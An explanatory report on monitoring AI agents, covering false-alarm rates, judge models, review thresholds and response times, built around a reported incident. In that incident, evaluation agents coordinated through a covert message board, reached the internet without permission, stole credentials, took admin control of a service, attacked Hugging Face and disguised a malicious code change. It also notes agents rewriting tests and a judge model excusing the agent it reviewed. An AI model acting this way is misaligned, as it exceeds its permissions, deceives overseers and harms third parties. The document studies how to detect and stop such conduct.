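People can see shared misbehavior without understanding its importance, as happened in the OpenAI incident. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool reported a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and learned that they were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The main attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. In a related problem at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some defective training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

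An operator can measure how often auditors recognize misbehavior by adding known bad runs to their sample without telling them which ones they are. If the auditors find 16 of 20, they recognize about 80% of that kind of misbehavior. The result may not apply to a kind that nobody has identified yet.

### A comparison model from another family

An operator can run another developer's model on the same tasks and compare the two models' behavior. If one model's agents rewrite tests in every run and the other's almost never do, the difference is worth investigating. Running both models on every task doubles the number of runs, so a sample is more practical. The comparison fails when both models have the same habit, which is plausible if the task rewards cheating.

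A model from another family can also serve as a judge. This is cheaper than human audits and can cover every run, but the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given too. The paper recommends measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, using questions with known answers.

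Using a judge from a different company does not guarantee independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found stronger error correlations among the most accurate judges than in their main panel, even when the judges came from different companies. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families but supplied only about two votes' worth of information, and no way of weighting their votes could raise that to three. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answer doesn't make its errors more independent either. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, this reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. Their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the written answers.

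In the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, the judge was not independent of the agents it reviewed. They relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A fixed reference is supposed to prevent the mistake of counting the fleet's approval in an agent's favor.

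Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the available time without AI help. An operator in the same position could have a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis, and have people read a random sample of the original logs instead of only the excerpts the judge selected.

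### Judging the agents' reasoning

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August, which reads the reasoning that agents write before they act, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If "breach" refers to the first data extraction, early on July 11, the page would have come within about a day and a half of the first message on the main board. OpenAI had similar monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring in place did not alert the researchers conducting the tests.

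The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking outside systems. A monitor with a fixed description of forbidden conduct could flag such statements no matter how many agents made them. But OpenAI also says that for its retrospective reviews, it used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall (the share of bad cases they find) on the types of behavior in this incident. Success on a known incident is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the next one, especially if agents learn to reason less openly. OpenAI's claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misbehavior in a single run is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions of runs. A stronger test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents its developers had not studied, and count how often it paged someone about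 ordinary work.

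## False alarms, their cost and the response

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all the runs it checks are well behaved. The operator then has to decide which alarms to respond to and how strongly.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator completes 10,000 runs a day and one of them misbehaves. A monitor with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

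| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

Better detection hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising the power from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The *base rate* is how common an event is before anyone looks at the alarm, and the fallacy is to ignore it. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be correct. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records,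 only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

Axelsson also worried about how people would respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. They might then ignore its alarms even when there were few enough to investigate.

Test results can hide the problem because test sets contain far more misbehavior than real work does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) partly corrects for this by calculating what share of a monitor's alarms would be correct if 8% of cases were bad. It calls a monitor informative if that share is at least 70% and the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases. A monitor that just meets both thresholds has a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. In the fleet with one bad run in 10,000, only about one in 370 of its alarms would be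 correct.

Most short runs contain too little evidence to lower the false-alarm rate much, unless the agent does something decisive. Operators therefore have to work with alarms that are probably false.

### When an alarm justifies a response

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the flagged run is misbehaving, C_F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and C_M the cost of failing to respond to a true one. Responding costs (1 − p)C_F on average in unnecessary work, and doing nothing costs pC_M. The operator should respond when

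p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss costs $10,000 more than responding would have, the rule gives these thresholds for three responses:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond if p is above | Highest false-alarm rate at which the response pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated look | $2 | 0.02% | 45% |
| Human review | $25 | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| Stopping the run | $500 | 4.8% | 0.18% |

The last column assumes 90% power and one misbehaving run in 10,000. When the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm, the probability p that the run is misbehaving is 0.9%, which justifies a second look or a human review but not stopping the run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, p is 8%, which also justifies stopping the run.

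The dollar figures are illustrative, and C_M is by far the hardest to estimate. The thresholds assume that the response prevents the whole loss. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the bad runs, the threshold for human review roughly doubles.

### What AI monitors achieve

Many operators use an AI model as the monitor. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 annotated cases of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. The cases cover safety and permission violations, answers biased by misleading hints, and "specification gaming", in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task.

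Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that balanced the two well. For four representative monitors, the results depended substantially on the instructions. The researchers first asked for a yes-or-no answer, then also asked the monitor to quote evidence of any misbehavior.

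| Monitor | Misses (yes or no) | False alarms (yes or no) | Misses (with evidence) | False alarms (with evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four models, but three of them raised many more false alarms. When asked for only a yes-or-no answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 85% of bad runs and 36% of good ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. That is just high enough to justify the $2 second look. Asking for evidence lowers the ratio to 1.6, which is too low. In the fleet of 10,000 runs, the yes-or-no version would flag about 3,600 good runs a day.

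These figures probably understate what a good monitor can do today. Yang and colleagues tested mainly inexpensive models, and stronger ones have appeared since. Many of the harmless responses also came from tasks with misleading hints or harmful requests, so they may look more suspicious than ordinary work.

Training a monitor on known misbehavior may not help with new kinds. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognize insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. Its miss rate on specification gaming in code, which includes tailoring a program to its tests, rose to 86%.

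### A second look, then a person

A monitor can reduce false alarms without checking every action carefully if it runs a quick filter first and closely checks only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for approving a coding agent's actions. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it answers.

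The first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the true ones. The miss rates come from 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

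If a second look worked equally well on whole runs, the operator's 101 daily alarms would fall to between five and six, and about 15% of those would be correct. This would save about $2,400 a day in human reviews, while the second looks would cost $200 a day and the additional missed harm about $1,000. If misses were more expensive, the second look could easily cost more than it saved.

The second look can also fail on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of this system on ambiguous tasks. The system blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (19%) and 22 of 111 that did not (20%), so in that test a block was practically no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

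People who have to review too many requests may do worse than the automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated system blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

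Anthropic sells the system it was testing. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and they were approving requests in the middle of other work. A security analyst reading a few flagged logs should do better. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad runs, the threshold for human review would rise from 0.25% to about 1.8%. The five or six alarms left after the second look would still be worth reviewing, but the original 101 would not.

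Reviewers have limited time, so the ranking of alarms matters as well as their number. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce success when they have failed. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best AI judge for the same amount of human review. An operator should therefore test a simple statistical detector before assuming a large model will rank runs better.

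### Stopping the action instead of the run

An agent's run can continue after an alarm. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and prompts a person for input. If no person is available, it ends the process.

Blocking a flagged action instead of ending the run keeps the harm from each false alarm (C_F) low. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of harmless runs with 100 independent actions would have at least one action blocked. Ending all those runs would make the agent nearly useless for long tasks, but after a blocked action the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

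However, a block gives a misbehaving agent a chance to try something else. The limit on repeated blocks helps, but an agent that finds an unguarded route on its second attempt never reaches that limit. For severe actions, such as using stolen credentials, the operator may reasonably stop the run after a single alarm because C_M is large.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

The operator can also choose the alarm threshold to limit the share of alarms that are false. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average of this share, counted as zero when there are no alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends controlling the FDR in large-scale monitoring because simply making every test stricter also suppresses true alarms.

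For a batch, such as all of yesterday's runs, the operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Calculate each run's p-value from a fixed or inherited baseline.
2. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/n, where q is the allowed FDR.
4. Flag the runs with the k smallest p-values.

With 10,000 runs and q = 10%, the limit is 0.00001 for the smallest p-value, 0.00002 for the second smallest, and so on. If the four smallest are 0.000002, 0.000015, 0.00004 and 0.0002, the procedure flags the two runs with the smallest p-values.

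When only one run misbehaves, this procedure is as strict as allowing a 10% chance of any false alarm in the whole batch. It becomes more lenient when many runs look suspicious. If 100 runs have very small p-values, for example, the limit rises to about 0.001. The procedure is therefore better suited to misbehavior that affects dozens of siblings. On a day when every run is well behaved, any alarm is false, so the guarantee means there is at most a 10% chance of an alarm.

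The cost threshold is still needed alongside an FDR limit, because the limit applies to the average alarm in a batch and the weakest one may be much less reliable. A 10% limit would also be far too strict for a $25 review that can prevent a $10,000 loss. It makes more sense for an expensive response, such as suspending every flagged customer's agents.

Agents finish throughout the day, though, and waiting for a complete batch delays the alarms. *Alpha-investing* methods, such as *e-GAI* (2025), handle a stream by treating the permitted error as a budget. Each run gets its own p-value limit, α_t, based only on earlier results. One common rule keeps

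α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t ≤ q × max(1, number of alarms so far).

Each run uses up part of the budget, and each alarm after the first adds q to it. If alarms are rare, the budget runs low. A budget of 0.1 spread over 30 days with 10,000 runs a day leaves a limit of about 1 in 3 million per run, which few runs could reach.

*Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) uses a version that gradually forgets the past. It controls

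FDR_t = E[F_t / max(1, A_t)],

where A_t counts all alarms so far and F_t counts the false ones. An alarm from s runs ago has a weight of δ^s in both counts, with δ slightly below 1. If δ is 0.9999, the memory covers roughly the last 10,000 runs, or one day. The operator can then keep a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per run indefinitely, the same as for the smallest p-value in the daily batch.

When people review the flagged runs, the operator learns which alarms were false. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) presents methods that use this feedback to detect more while still controlling the error rate.

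For a chart that tracks the whole deployment, an occasional false alarm may matter more than the share of alarms that are false. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the past month, and sets the threshold by simulation.

### Grouping alarms with a common cause

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent runs and for some kinds of positive dependence, but it applies only on average, so false alarms can still arrive in bursts. Suppose a tool fails while 500 agents are using it, and their retries raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 30%. The operator gets 150 false alarms instead of 5, all with the same cause. Reviewing them separately at 15 minutes each would take 37.5 hours.

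The monitor can group alarms into one case when they occur within, say, an hour of each other and involve the same tool, error message, outside address or prompt version. A reviewer then looks for the common cause and checks it against the tool's own logs.

The operator shouldn't dismiss the whole group once an outage explains most of it. If one of the 150 agents also stole a password, a reviewer who reads five logs has about a 3% chance of seeing it. The monitor should score each run again without the actions that the outage explains. This would remove retries from the scores but still count the use of a stolen password.

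A burst can also come from shared misbehavior, and the agents may have caused the outage themselves. At OpenAI, heavy agent activity made the software service that the agents were using unavailable late on July 4, 2026, and an alert followed on July 5. According to OpenAI, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized storage areas and add-ons that could run commands, which showed that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. A rule that automatically blamed the outage for any unusual behavior during it would have misled them.

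### Alarms that come too late for the instance

Many alarms arrive after the instance has ended. The monitor may need time to gather evidence, and it may also run only at set intervals. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector that scans office computers every hour for unapproved agents. In the paper's experiment, about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. An agent that runs once for ten minutes has a one-in-six chance of being active during an hourly scan.

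To protect the siblings after a late alarm, the operator has to remove whatever caused the misbehavior. If the agent followed an attacker's instructions in a bug report, the operator can delete the report before other agents read it, cancel any stolen passwords and block the address that received them. Speed still matters, because a deployment that starts 500 instances a day will start about 42 more during a two-hour delay.

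If a reviewer confirms that a finished run misbehaved, the operator should also remove it from the data used for the population prior, recalculate any pooled baseline that included it, and check past runs for the same behavior. The operator should keep the run's log, which can be used to test the next version of the monitor.

OpenAI has tried to shorten the whole sequence since the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor whose first stage reads the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to slower AI investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitor. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

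For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The whole delay can last an hour, and nearly all of it comes before the decision.

Removing the human decision in the clearest cases can shorten the response time. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is sensible when no legitimate task needs the internet, because false alarms should then be rare.

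### True alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the main attack on Hugging Face on July 11, and its security tools raised another alert afterward.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| June 27 | A scan of the internal network | Staff identified the source but let the evaluation continue |
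| July 5 | Signs of a takeover after the outage | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual requests involving access rights | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The June 27 alert was correct and fairly early, since agents had obtained administrator rights in the software service only the evening before. The failure was the later decision to let the run continue. Two days later, agents were running their own commands inside the service.

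In the decision rule, p was already close to 1 because the responders knew that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed the decision. Staff presumably underestimated C_M, the harm from letting the agents continue. That would be an easy mistake in a test of hacking skills, where scanning a network might look like part of the job.

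The response on July 5 was much stronger, but it dealt mainly with weaknesses in the service. OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests agents could make. It then restarted the evaluations, and by just after midnight UTC on July 8 an agent had reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The people who had investigated in June knew about the board, so part of the failure was that this knowledge did not reach those leaders.

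A security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. Though late, the alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face credentials its agents had taken, and so to its own role in the attack.

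Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might not have prevented the attack. The model had learned some of these habits in training, and a later evaluation with the same impossible tasks could have ended the same way. But a pause would have given OpenAI two weeks to discover this before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The 30-minute rule now requires staff to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false, so they must pause when they are unsure. The rule might not have changed the outcome on June 27, when staff understood the activity and judged it acceptable. To address such cases, OpenAI is writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include unauthorized coordination between agents, which the responders found on June 27.
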